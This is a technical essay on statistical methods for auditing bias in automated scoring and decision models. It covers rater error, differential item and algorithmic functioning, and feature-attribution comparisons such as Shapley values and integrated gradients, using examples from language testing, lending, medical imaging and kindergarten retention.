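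The reason is that an imperfect model pulls its predictions towards the overall average. If a blind model's scores have a correlation of r with human scores, its average error for a group is

−(1 − r²)(μ_g − μ),

where μ_g is the group's average human score and μ is everyone's. The German speakers averaged 3.35, about 0.6 above the overall average. With r = .83, the formula says they should lose 0.31 × 0.6, or about 0.19 points, and in the simulation their average did fall to 3.16. The Japanese speakers, who averaged 2.29, gain about 0.14 points.

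The same reasoning gives the overall score difference for any blind model:

overall score difference = (1 − r²) × η²,

where η² is the share of the variance in human scores that lies between the groups. For random scores r is zero, so the 18.9% in the table is η² itself. The formula then gives 5.9% and 1.1% for the two noisy models, very close to the simulated results.

As a check, Loukina and colleagues selected 2,700 responses so that every language group had the same distribution of human scores. The differences for the three blind models were no longer significant, while the overall difference for the countries-only model rose to 35%.

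A blind model with a correlation of .67 would have an overall score difference of about 10%, so the increase from 1.7% to 4.5% after screening is not a sign that dropping features introduced a new bias. The full model gave German speakers higher scores than Spanish speakers with the same human score, which partly offset the pull towards the average. Dropping features reduced this advantage, so the pull showed more in the overall score difference.

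German speakers still lose points, and this matters to someone who just misses a required score, regardless of which measure detects it. But the remedy is to make the model more accurate, especially at the ends of the scale, rather than to look for something unusual in how the engine handles German speakers.

ETS has added the three measures to RSMTool, its open-source program for evaluating scoring models. According to RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, version 7.0 also replaced an older comparison of group averages that was very sensitive to the distribution of scores. RSMTool's *Additional fairness analyses* calls the two overall measures "outcome fairness" and the conditional one "process fairness". It says that a difference in process fairness means the scoring model treats the groups differently, but this claim is too strong because the human scores contain errors.

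### Random error in the human scores

The simulations built their features from the recorded human scores, so they treated those scores as exact. In the real data, raters scored about 6% of the responses twice, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.66. Because human scores contain error, people with the same human score can differ in expected true score if their groups have different averages, just as they can when matched on a test score.

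The published figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. Rater error accounts for 34% of the variance in human scores, and differences between language groups account for 18.9%. Error is therefore 0.34/0.81, or 42%, of the variance within a group. By Kelley's formula, people from two groups with the same human score differ in expected true score by 0.42 times the difference in group averages. The full model's score rises by about 0.71²/0.66, or 0.76 points, for each point of true score. So even if the model treated every language alike, its scores for people with the same human score would differ between two groups by about 0.32 (0.76 × 0.42) times the difference in group averages.

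The table compares this estimate with the differences that Loukina and colleagues found in the 2,700 selected responses. Each figure is relative to Spanish speakers, who averaged 2.92.

| Native language | Average human score | Difference expected from rater error | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.35 | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Arabic | 2.74 | −0.06 | Not significant |
| Korean | 2.63 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
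| Chinese | 2.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | −0.20 | −0.31 |

The estimate assumes linear relationships and equal rater error in every group, but it correctly predicts the direction of every difference and accounts for at least about two thirds of each significant one. I think most of the apparent unequal treatment probably came from matching on a noisy score. The rest may be real or reflect the missing content features, since a model that measures only pronunciation would favor speakers whose pronunciation is better than their ideas.

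The feature screen has the same weakness. The best single feature had a correlation of 0.63 with human scores. By similar arithmetic, even if such a feature were perfectly fair, native language would explain about 2.5% of its variance at equal human scores, just under the 3% limit. A screen like this can remove the features that measure proficiency best.

Having more raters score each response would make the scores more reliable. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French essays, used one corpus in which each rater typically determined half of an essay's score and another in which no rater determined more than about a tenth. If agreement between raters is 0.66, averaging ten raters' scores raises the reliability to 0.95. If more raters would cost too much, analysts could adapt SIBTEST's correction, which adjusts both groups to the same expected true score.

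### Bias that raters share

Averaging scores from more raters does not remove a bias the raters share. Suppose raters give focal-group speakers 0.3 points less than equally proficient reference-group speakers, and a model learns to do the same. Among speakers with the same human score, the model's scores match the raters' scores in both groups, so the conditional score difference is zero. A fair model would score focal-group speakers higher than the raters did, so it would look biased in their favour.

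The feature comparison is also misleading if raters score the focal group too harshly. Focal-group speakers with a score of 3 are then more proficient than reference-group speakers with a 3, so they will tend to be more fluent and make fewer errors. An analyst who trusted the raters might wrongly conclude that the fluency features favour the focal group and drop them.

Scoring responses twice doesn't reveal the problem either. RSMTool can estimate how well a model predicts true scores, allowing for random rater error. It calculates the variance of that error as

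Σ(H₁ − H₂)² / 2N,

where H₁ and H₂ are two raters' scores for the same response and N is the number of responses scored twice. If both raters take off 0.3 points, the difference between them stays the same, and the bias counts as part of the true score. Loukina and colleagues acknowledge that their human scores might be biased, but set the possibility aside for simplicity.

It helps to have a better measure of what the test is supposed to assess. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) used 116 answers from ninth-grade physics students in Hamburg, who had to explain why two astronauts can hear each other only when their helmets touch. A trained expert scored each answer separately for understanding of the physics and for quality of language. A second expert rescored a third of the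 answers and agreed closely with the first.

Feser and Tschisgale then had 11 AI systems score the students' understanding: nine conventional machine-learning models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. Among answers with the same expert score for understanding, every system was more likely to underrate the ones with weaker language. Each one-point drop on the five-level language scale multiplied the odds of an underestimate by between 1.3 and 3.9. The effect was statistically significant for only five systems, and the agreement among all 11 is weaker evidence than it looks because they scored the same answers. Earlier research had found the same bias in science teachers, so much of the effect might have disappeared if Feser and Tschisgale had matched the answers on ordinary teachers' scores instead of experts'.

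### Scorers without a list of features

Feature comparison requires features that people can interpret. A neural network's features are thousands of internal values with no obvious meaning, and a developer who asks a language model for a score may not see even those. Litman, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* that feature-based models are easier to explain, but neural models often predict scores better.

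The comparison of scores still works, because it needs only the human scores, the machine scores and each person's group. RSMTool can make this comparison for any scoring engine, and *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) uses the same three measures to compare essay scorers. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tests a fine-tuned open-weight language model on 12,100 essays by writers with 11 native languages. The model was about equally accurate on all eight essay questions, none of which it had seen in training. But within every proficiency band, its scores were systematically higher for native speakers of some languages than for others. A band can cover a wide range of proficiency, so some of this gap may reflect real differences within the bands.

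Score comparisons don't show which properties of the writing cause a difference. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) tried to examine the internals of a scoring model. They trained XLNet, a neural language model, to score school essays and tested it on 10,356 others. Among students with the same human score, it scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys and Black students 0.07 lower than white students. In both comparisons, the model gave higher scores to the group with the higher average human score, a pattern that random rater error would also produce.

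Kwako and Ormerod then froze XLNet and trained a simple classifier to predict each student's group from the internal values the network uses for scoring. In most cases the classifier did little better than chance. The exception was English-learner status on one essay question, where agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is the closest equivalent to a feature comparison for a neural scorer, but they did not match students on human score at this stage, so the classifier may simply have detected weaker writing. Its success also doesn't show that the scoring layer uses the group information.

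For generative models, *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* recommends saliency maps instead of DFF. The maps highlight the words that most influenced a score, so that experts can judge whether those words are relevant. The authors warn that these explanations also need checking, and recommend collecting at least some human ratings for comparison.

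They also had GPT-4, now an old model, score essays from several tests. On essays for the GRE, a graduate admission test, its median score was one point higher than the human score for essays that humans scored 1, 2 or 3, and one point lower for essays that humans scored 6. A model that compresses the range of scores like this will underrate strong groups and overrate weak ones, even if it scores every group in the same way. Anyone auditing a generative scorer should therefore check for this compression before looking for a group-specific cause.

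### Comparing DIF under human and AI scoring

If a test has several questions, the analyst can look for DIF in the human scores as well, instead of taking them as the truth. The software package aiDIF, which Hait (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning for AI-Scored Assessments*, describes, does this by analysing the same test under human scoring and again under AI scoring. For each item i, it calculates

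DIFᵢ(AI) − DIFᵢ(human).

If an item is harder for the focal group by 0.1 in log-odds when humans score it and by 0.5 when the AI does, switching to AI scoring adds 0.4 to the group's disadvantage. Because human and AI scores for the same responses are correlated, the package resamples test takers to estimate how precise this difference is.

The package also sorts items by whether they have significant DIF under human scoring and under AI scoring. An item is "introduced" if it has DIF only under AI scoring and "masked" if it has DIF only under human scoring. The label "masked" can mislead, because if human raters were biased on that item and the AI is not, the AI has removed a bias rather than hidden one. Hait warns against relying on the labels alone, because an item can cross the significance threshold by chance.

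A bias that raters show on only one item can now be visible, even if the AI has copied it, because the item will have DIF under both human and AI scoring. But if the AI marks the focal group down equally on every item, its scores look like those of a less able group. By default, the package's analysis of raw scores therefore assumes that the switch to AI scoring affects the groups equally on most items, and measures each item against that majority. In Hait's simulations, skipping this step produced false positives in about 16% of tests at the 5% level when the groups differed in ability and the AI's scores separated ability levels less sharply than human scores did.

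Differential item functioning analysis also misses raters who are equally harsh towards the focal group on every question. Finding them requires anchor items that don't depend on raters, and Kwako and Ormerod knew of no public essay data set that had any. A multiple-choice section could supply such items, but multiple-choice questions and essays test different skills, and groups that are equal in one may differ in the other.

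## Comparing feature attributions between groups with the same outcome

Comparing raw feature values can show a large difference between groups in a feature that the model hardly uses. Suppose, among applicants who repaid a loan, reference-group members have lived at their current address 40 months longer on average than focal-group members. If the model adds 0.001 points per month, this difference accounts for only 0.04 points of any gap in scores, and a much smaller difference in income could account for more. Attributions avoid this problem because they measure how much each feature contributed to the output.

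In a linear model, the attribution of feature k is its weight times its value, wₖxₖ. The weighted gaps in essay features were attributions of this kind. Analysts often measure the value from a baseline, a reference input such as the average applicant. The attribution is then wₖ(xₖ − bₖ), where bₖ is the baseline's value for feature k. These attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness.

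### Attributions for models that are not linear

When features interact, no single weight describes how much each one matters. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are features. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have the person's values and the rest have baseline values. With n features, the Shapley value of feature j is

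φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of features in S and the sum runs over every set that leaves out j. This is the same as adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when j is added.

For example, suppose a score rises by 4 points from the baseline if we add only an applicant's income, by 2 if we add only their credit history, and by 10 if we add both. Income adds 4 points when it comes first and 8 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. Credit history adds 2 when it comes first and 6 when it comes second, so its value is 4.

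Integrated gradients is another method, for models whose output changes smoothly. It moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the person's values x, and averages the slope of the output f with respect to each feature along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ dα, with the slope taken at b + α(x − b).

Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, and in a linear model both attribute wₖ(xₖ − bₖ) to feature k, but they can disagree in other models. For example, if a model's output is X₁X₂² and the baseline is zero for both features, a person with X₁ = 3 and X₂ = 1 has an output of 3. Shapley values attribute 1.5 to each feature, while integrated gradients attribute 1 to X₁ and 2 to X₂.

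### Group averages without matching

Maeda and Lu used SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values, to explain predictions of DIF. According to its documentation, SHAP's group-difference plot shows the difference in mean attribution between two groups for each feature. By completeness, these differences add up to the difference between the model's mean outputs for the two groups. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) similarly divides the gap in selection rates among features.

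The SHAP tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* tests the plot on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, among whom men and women are equally likely to default. When the simulation understates women's incomes, their predicted risk rises and the plot correctly shows a large bar for income. In another scenario, the records understate women's job histories and defaults. The first error raises women's predicted risk and the second lowers it, so the average outputs for men and women hardly differ, but the plot shows two large bars in opposite directions. The simulation is an easy case for the method because each tree in the model has only one split, so there are no interactions between features.

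The plot compares the groups without matching them on outcome. Matching is unnecessary in the simulation because sex is unrelated to true default. But real groups often have different default rates, and then even a perfect model will show a gap between them. An analyst can match on the outcome by running the program on only the applicants who repaid, then on only those who defaulted.

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposed matching on the true outcome to express equalized odds in terms of attributions. However, it compares only the attribution of the protected attribute itself, such as sex. A model that never receives this attribute would pass the test, even if it used other features as proxies for it.

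In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) search for subgroups in which a feature is much more or less important than in the whole data set. In their example, bright students from a minority tend to study mathematics, while bright students in the population as a whole mostly study finance. A model that selects finance students would miss the minority's best students.

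In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the number of prior offences was much more important for a subgroup of mostly Native American and African American men. The model's false positive rate was only about 1% higher for this subgroup than overall, but training a separate model for it lowered that rate by 7.5%. The method doesn't match people on the outcome, so the feature may be more important in the subgroup simply because its members have more prior offences.

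Averages can also hide differences between groups, so *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) compares whole distributions of attributions. Comparing these distributions one feature at a time can still miss differences. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* proves that a model's outputs can differ between groups even when each feature's attributions have the same distribution in both groups.

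### Opposite differences that cancel

The lender from the earlier example gives 2 points per $10,000 of income and 1 point per year of credit history. Suppose it matches applicants on repayment instead of score. The table shows averages among those who repaid.

| | Reference group | Focal group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $65,000 (13 points) | $50,000 (10 points) | +3 |
| Credit history | 7 years (7 points) | 9 years (9 points) | −2 |
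| Score | 20 points | 19 points | +1 |

The scores differ by only 1 point because the two larger gaps mostly cancel. The gaps add up to the difference in score between the groups among people with the same outcome, which can be any size. If analysts matched people on the model's own score instead, the gaps would have to add up to zero.

The hidden gaps can still matter because changing the weights would again affect the groups differently. The gaps also cancel only on average, so the cancellation doesn't help a focal-group applicant with a low income and a short credit history.

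Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, study this kind of cancellation in models that classify medical images. A neural network turns each image into a list of numerical features, and a linear formula turns these into a score. For each feature, they take the average contribution in one group and subtract the average among everyone with the same true label. If Δₖ is this difference for feature k, the group's score gap is ΣΔₖ. They measure cancellation by

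1 − |ΣΔₖ| / Σ|Δₖ|.

In the lending example, using the gap between the two groups, this is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

Özbulak and colleagues trained 960 models to recognise either malignant skin lesions in men and women or glaucoma in Asian, Black and white patients. They used three existing training penalties that discourage differences in outputs between groups with the same true label, and tested whether adding a penalty on Σ|Δₖ| helped. The error gap in the table is the equalized odds difference, in percentage points.

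| Images | Output penalty | Error gap, without → with attribution penalty | Cancellation, without → with attribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | MeanEodd | 5.5 → 4.2 | 0.74 → 0.35 |
| Skin | Fairret | 5.9 → 3.8 | 0.63 → 0.45 |
| Skin | DiffEodd | 6.0 → 3.7 | 0.78 → 0.44 |
| Eye | MeanEodd | 8.3 → 6.1 | 0.73 → 0.46 |
| Eye | Fairret | 8.3 → 7.2 | 0.68 → 0.29 |
| Eye | DiffEodd | 7.2 → 6.6 | 0.83 → 0.44 |

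Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases, changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. So in models trained only to equalise outputs, most of the attribution disparity cancelled out.

The evidence that the new penalty reduces error gaps is weaker than it appears from the table. Özbulak and colleagues tried five strengths of each output penalty alone, but 25 combinations of output and attribution penalties. For each approach, they picked the version with the smallest error gap among those that met a minimum accuracy. The smallest of 25 noisy results will usually be below the smallest of five, even if the added penalty does nothing. Trying the same number of settings for both approaches would be a fairer test.

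A high cancellation ratio can also arise by chance. If 100 features have independent gaps that vary randomly around zero, the ratio will typically be about 0.9, because the positive and negative gaps mostly cancel.

For features inside a neural network, the ratio also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Without changing the model's predictions, you could rotate the features so that the first one carried the whole weighted sum and the rest had zero weight. No contributions would then cancel, so the ratio would be zero. The ratio is therefore more meaningful for inputs such as income and credit history, which have a fixed meaning.

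Groups can also have similar attributions but very different error rates. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, trained a model to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It detected 77% of cases among patients of Indian origin and 54% among Caucasian patients. They averaged maps of which parts of the image the model used as evidence, and compared the averages between ethnic groups on a scale where 1 means identical. With one mapping method, each group's average similarity to the others was between 0.89 and 0.92. It was between 0.79 and 0.87 among patients with the mildest grade of disease, and between 0.87 and 0.90 at the next grade.

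However, Djoumessi and Berens used only correctly classified images, which excludes the missed cases responsible for the difference in detection. They also scaled every map to the same total, so two groups could have identical maps even if the evidence was much weaker in one. Differences in severity may explain part of the difference in detection. In the full data set, 69% of the diseased images from patients of Indian origin were beyond the mildest grade, compared with 54% of those from Caucasian patients.

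### One person compared with two typical profiles

Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG) keeps the person the same and changes the baseline. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, calculate it in four steps:

1. find the average feature values of each group among people with the same true label as the person;
2. calculate the person's integrated gradients twice, using each group's average as the baseline;
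3. scale each set of attributions to the same overall length;
4. measure how much the two sets differ.

A model that treats everyone identically can still produce a large difference, which Popoola and Sheppard interpret as a sign that the model's reasoning depends on the group. Suppose the lender from the last example evaluates an applicant with an income of $60,000 and 10 years of credit history. Among people who repaid, the average income is $50,000 in the reference group and $40,000 in the focal group, and both groups average 8 years of credit history. Relative to the reference group's averages, the applicant's income and credit history contribute 2 points each. Relative to the focal group's averages, income contributes 4 points and credit history 2. The explanations differ even though the lender uses the same formula for everyone and doesn't know which group the applicant belongs to.

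In a linear model, the two attributions of feature k differ, before scaling, by wₖ(b_focal,k − b_reference,k), where the b's are the two groups' averages for that feature. The applicant's own values cancel out, leaving the gap in average contribution between groups with the same label. In this case, GCIG therefore measures much the same thing as the comparison of medical images. A model can reduce the gap by relying less on features that differ between the groups.

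Popoola and Sheppard added GCIG as a training penalty, alongside one for unequal error rates, and called the result FairX. The table compares FairX with ordinary training on four standard data sets.

| Data set | GCIG, ordinary → FairX | Error-rate gap, ordinary → FairX |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.333 → 0.120 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.023 → 0.023 |
| Adult income | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.142 → 0.141 |
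| Bank marketing | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.076 → 0.062 |

The F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, changed by less than 0.01 on every data set. The penalty reduced GCIG as intended, but the error-rate gap changed little or not at all except on German Credit. Across 140 trained models, the error-rate gap explained only 5.9% of the variation in GCIG. Cancellation could produce such a weak relationship, but so could the scaling in the third step, which discards the size of the attributions.

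The COMPAS results need checking. In a separate experiment on the same data, GCIG without any fairness penalty was 0.030, compared with 0.193 in the table, and the full method reduced it by just 24%. The models in that experiment also predicted reoffending with an AUC of about 0.98, while the prison risk tools described earlier had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.77. The AUC may be so high because one of the features indicated whether the person had reoffended.

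### Dividing an error-rate gap among features

In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) use Shapley values to explain a gap in error rates rather than in scores. Their example predicts whether people in a census data set earn more than $50,000, from age, years of education, weekly hours and marital status. They examine the true positive rate, the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies, which restricts the comparison to people with the same true outcome.

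In the first stage, the players are men and women. The method calculates the true positive rate for men, for women, and for both together, divides each rate by the 50% expected from random guessing, and splits the combined result into two Shapley values, one for each group. With two groups, the difference between these values equals the difference between the groups' rates, so this stage measures the gap but does not explain it.

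In the second stage, the players are the four features. The method repeats the first stage for each subset of features, dropping the rest, and divides each group's value among the features. Subtracting each feature's contribution for women from its contribution for men gives that feature's share of the gap.

In percentage terms, the model identified about 84% of high-earning men and 60% of high-earning women. The table divides this gap of about 24 percentage points among the features in two ways. The Equal Surplus rule, an alternative to Shapley values, assigns each feature the amount it contributes alone and divides the remainder equally.

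| Feature | Shapley | Equal Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +21.5 | +40.9 |
| Weekly hours | +14.0 | +10.9 |
| Education | +3.4 | −7.6 |
| Marital status | −14.8 | −20.1 |
| Total | +24.1 | +24.1 |

Age and hours widen the gap, while marital status partly offsets them. Removing marital status because it is an obvious stand-in for gender might therefore make the gap larger. Education's contribution is not significantly different from zero under either rule.

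The size of each contribution depends heavily on the rule, as the figures for age show. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues apply five rules and accept a feature as a source of unfairness if at least three of them show a significant difference. This avoids relying on one unusual rule, but all five rules use the same data and model, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

The choice of error rate determines how people are matched between groups. Comparing true or false positive rates matches people with the same true outcome. Comparing positive predictive values, the share of positive predictions that are correct, matches people with the same prediction. Comparing selection rates involves no matching.

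| Method | What it compares | Matched on |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP group-difference plot | Two groups' average attributions | Nothing, unless the analyst selects people with the same outcome |
| Feature importance disparity | A subgroup and the whole data set | Nothing |
| Cancellation in medical images | A group's average contributions and everyone's | True label |
| GCIG | One person's attributions from two baselines | The person is the same, and the baselines share the person's true label |
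| Two-stage Shapley | Feature contributions to a gap in rates | True label, prediction or nothing, depending on the rate |

### Dependence on the baseline

Attributions can change completely with the baseline, as *FRInGe* (2026) notes for integrated gradients. Suppose a model's output is X₁X₂. Among people with the same outcome, everyone in the reference group has X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1, and everyone in the focal group has X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, so the output is 2 in both groups. With a baseline of 0 for both features, each feature contributes 1 in both groups, and there is no attribution gap. With a baseline of 1 for both, only X₁ contributes in the reference group and only X₂ in the focal group, so the gaps are +1 for X₁ and −1 for X₂.

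The usual reply is that both results are correct answers to different questions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes this point about integrated gradients. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Reporting them makes results easier to interpret, but an auditor still has to choose a baseline and could choose one that makes the model look fair. Averaging over many baselines reduces the influence of any single one.

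For comparisons between groups, there is a stronger reply. If both groups share a baseline and the model simply adds up separate effects of the features, the baseline cancels when we subtract one group's attributions from the other's. In a linear model, for instance,

wₖ(x_reference − bₖ) − wₖ(x_focal − bₖ) = wₖ(x_reference − x_focal).

The choice of a shared baseline therefore matters only when features interact.

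Separate baselines for each group don't cancel in this way. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and another who earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. If each is measured from their own group's average, the first applicant gets more credit for income ($10,000 against $7,000) despite earning less. If both are measured from the first group's average, the figures are $10,000 and $12,000. This is a good argument for a shared baseline, and it also applies to GCIG, Popoola and Sheppard's own method, which deliberately compares explanations from different baselines.

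### Correlated features

Suppose X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and the groups differ by 1 on both among people with the same outcome. A model with weights of 1 and 0 gives the same scores as one with weights of 3 and −2. The attribution gaps are 1 and 0 in the first model, but 3 and −2 in the second, which has a cancellation ratio of 0.8. The apparent cancellation comes entirely from how the second model divides the weight between the two copies.

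Shapley values also depend on how the features left out of a set are handled. The marginal version replaces them with baseline values, regardless of the values of the other features. The conditional version averages the output over people who have the same values for the features in the set. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions generally agree only if the features are independent. For the model with weights of 1 and 0, the marginal version gives all the credit to X₁. The conditional version splits the credit equally, because X₂ gives the same information as X₁.

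The marginal version shows which inputs the formula uses, although it may test combinations of values that no real person has. The conditional version shows which inputs carry information about the output. When features are nearly interchangeable, adding their attributions together is safer. In the example, the combined gap is 1 for both models and both versions.

*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) raises the related objection that dividing a disparity among features ignores causal relations between them. For example, if an employer's discrimination lowers the focal group's incomes, the method attributes the resulting disparity to income. This correctly identifies the input through which the disparity reaches the score, but not the discrimination that caused it.

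### Legitimate differences

An attribution combines how the model treats a feature with the value that a person has. Suppose a model gives income a weight of w_R in the reference group and w_F in the focal group, and the average incomes are x_R and x_F. The attribution gap is

w_Rx_R − w_Fx_F = w_R(x_R − x_F) + (w_R − w_F)x_F.

The first part comes from a difference in incomes and the second from a difference in treatment. If the weights are equal, only the first part remains, and it may be legitimate. Matching on repayment doesn't remove this part, because the people who repaid can still differ in income between groups.

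SHAP's plot, like a comparison of raw features, cannot show whether a difference between the groups is real or comes from a reporting error, as the tutorial acknowledges. Correcting the records would remove a difference caused by reporting errors but not a real one.

Matching people more closely can help separate differences in how a model treats them from differences in their circumstances. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard pair each person with someone from the other group who has the same true label and the most similar financial features, such as income and credit score. They then compute feature attributions for both people's outputs using the same baseline. If the match is close, a difference in the attributions for income is much stronger evidence that the model treats the two people differently, although it can also arise because income interacts with a feature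 left out of the matching.

In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) state the general condition that explanations should have the same distribution in every group among people with the same task-relevant features. This has the form of the condition for no DIF, with the explanation replacing the answer and the relevant features replacing ability. Popoola and Sheppard stress that meeting the condition would not prove a model fair, partly because developers can manipulate a model so that common explanation methods hide its discrimination.

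The condition also depends on which features count as relevant. Popoola and Sheppard include income and length of credit history in their lending example, but exclude home address because it is closely related to race. Credit history can reflect past exclusion from borrowing, so someone could reasonably object to matching on it too.

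## Testing a model's decisions after matching on legitimate grounds

An analyst can also test a model's decisions directly instead of its features. Suk and Han adapt DIF analysis for this. In their main example, an algorithm advises teachers on which children should repeat kindergarten. The algorithm's decision replaces the test item, and a fair attribute replaces ability. A fair attribute is one or more variables that give legitimate grounds for the decision. Here it is the children's earlier test results.

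Let D = 1 mean that the algorithm recommends repeating the year, and write W for the fair attribute and A for group. The decisions are free of differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) if, at every value of W,

P(D = 1 | W, A = reference) = P(D = 1 | W, A = focal).

Like DIF, DAF can be uniform or nonuniform. For example, an algorithm might raise boys' odds of repeating the year by the same factor at every level of achievement, or only among low achievers.

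Machine-learning researchers already have a name for this condition, D ⊥ A | W. They call it conditional statistical parity, and DAF is its negation, as Suk and Han acknowledge. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (2020) points out that a condition of this form includes two other criteria as special cases. It becomes independence (also called statistical parity when applied to decisions) if W is empty, and separation if W is the recorded outcome.

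DIF analysis adds ready-made tests and the distinction between uniform and nonuniform differences. Suk and Han compared the tests on simulated data with 1,000 people in each group. In the simulations with DAF, they set the group effects to 0.4 in log-odds. The table shows how often each test gave a significant result at the 5% level.

| Pattern in the decisions | Raw gap | Mantel-Haenszel | Logistic regression | Residual test |
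|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DAF | 4.0% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Uniform DAF | 94.5% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Nonuniform DAF that cancels out | 4.1% | 4.8% | 80.7% | 76.9% |
| Nonuniform DAF that favours one group overall | 88.9% | 93.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

In the third row, one group has the advantage at low values of W and the other at high values. An auditor who compared only the overall decision rates would almost always pass this algorithm.

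### The residual test

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of a decision change in a straight line with W, and it can give false alarms if they don't. Suk and Han's residual test avoids this assumption. The analyst

1. predicts the decision from W alone, without using group, by combining several methods such as random forests and neural networks;
2. subtracts each person's predicted value from their actual decision (0 or 1) to get a residual;
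3. compares the average residual between the groups, to look for uniform DAF;
4. compares the average squared residual between the groups, to look for nonuniform DAF;
5. combines the two differences into a chi-square statistic with two degrees of freedom, to look for DAF of either kind.

If the algorithm holds back more focal-group children than W predicts, their average residual is positive. Differences in opposite directions can cancel in this average, which is why the test also needs the squares. Suppose W predicts a probability q, and the true probability in one group is p. The average squared residual is then

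p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − 2q) + q².

At the same W, the groups' averages therefore differ by (p_focal − p_reference)(1 − 2q). The factor 1 − 2q is positive where the decision is uncommon (q < ½) and negative where it is common (q > ½). If p_focal − p_reference also changes sign near q = ½, the products all have the same sign and add up instead of cancelling.

This works less well for rare decisions. If q is about 0.04 for everyone, 1 − 2q is always about 0.92, so the squared residuals give almost the same information as the plain ones. The fourth step then reacts to uniform DAF and can miss differences that cancel. Even in the simulations, it gave a significant result in 9% to 10% of data sets that had only uniform DAF. For a rare decision, the product of W and group in a logistic regression better indicates whether DAF is nonuniform.

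*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes Condor, a related test for rankings. It removes the parts of the ranking and the protected attributes that the task-relevant features explain, then tests whether the remainders are still associated.

### Children held back in kindergarten

Suk and Han tried their tests on data from 11,532 pupils in a national American study that began in 1998. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict from 60 variables whether a child's school had held the child back. The variables included gender, race, ethnicity and poverty, which Suk and Han treated as protected.

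For the fair attribute, they used tests of reading, mathematics and general knowledge that the children took in the autumn and spring of kindergarten. They used factor analysis to reduce the six scores to one measure of achievement because the scores were closely related. The algorithm recommended repeating the year if the predicted probability reached a threshold, which they varied from 0.25 to 0.50.

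Overall retention rates differed significantly between groups at every threshold for all four protected variables, so statistical parity failed. After matching on achievement, all the methods found DAF by gender, race and ethnicity at thresholds of 0.40 and below. For poverty, the residual test found DAF but Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression did not. The evidence of DAF largely disappeared above 0.40, and Suk and Han concluded that a threshold in that range could make the algorithm free of DAF.

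But raising the threshold also makes retention rarer, which weakens the tests. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning*, Suk and Han (2024) report an average predicted probability of retention of only 0.039, so few children can have had a probability above 0.40.

Suppose each group has 2,000 children, all with the same test results. At a low threshold, the algorithm holds back 60 children in the reference group and 100 in the focal group. The odds ratio is 1.7 and the chi-square, without the continuity correction, is 10.4, which is highly significant. At a higher threshold, it holds back 6 and 10. The odds ratio is still 1.7, but the chi-square is only 1.0, which is not significant. The algorithm is just as unequal in relative terms but affects fewer children, and it would pass every DAF test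 if the threshold were so high that no child reached it.

The overall rates still differed significantly at a threshold of 0.50, so the decisions were common enough for at least that test to detect a difference. However, the overall differences include the groups' differences in achievement, so they are probably larger and easier to detect than the differences after matching.

Suk and Han also plotted the chance of retention against achievement at a threshold of 0.45. The groups' curves were mostly similar, but for race and poverty they separated somewhat at the lowest levels of achievement. Those levels matter most because they presumably contain most of the children the algorithm would hold back. At higher levels, both curves are bound to be near zero.

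I don't think the study shows that a higher threshold removed the unfairness. With 6 and 10 children held back, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.6 to 4.6, which is compatible with both no DAF and severe DAF. The analyst could also compare predicted probabilities at equal achievement, since every child has one regardless of the threshold.

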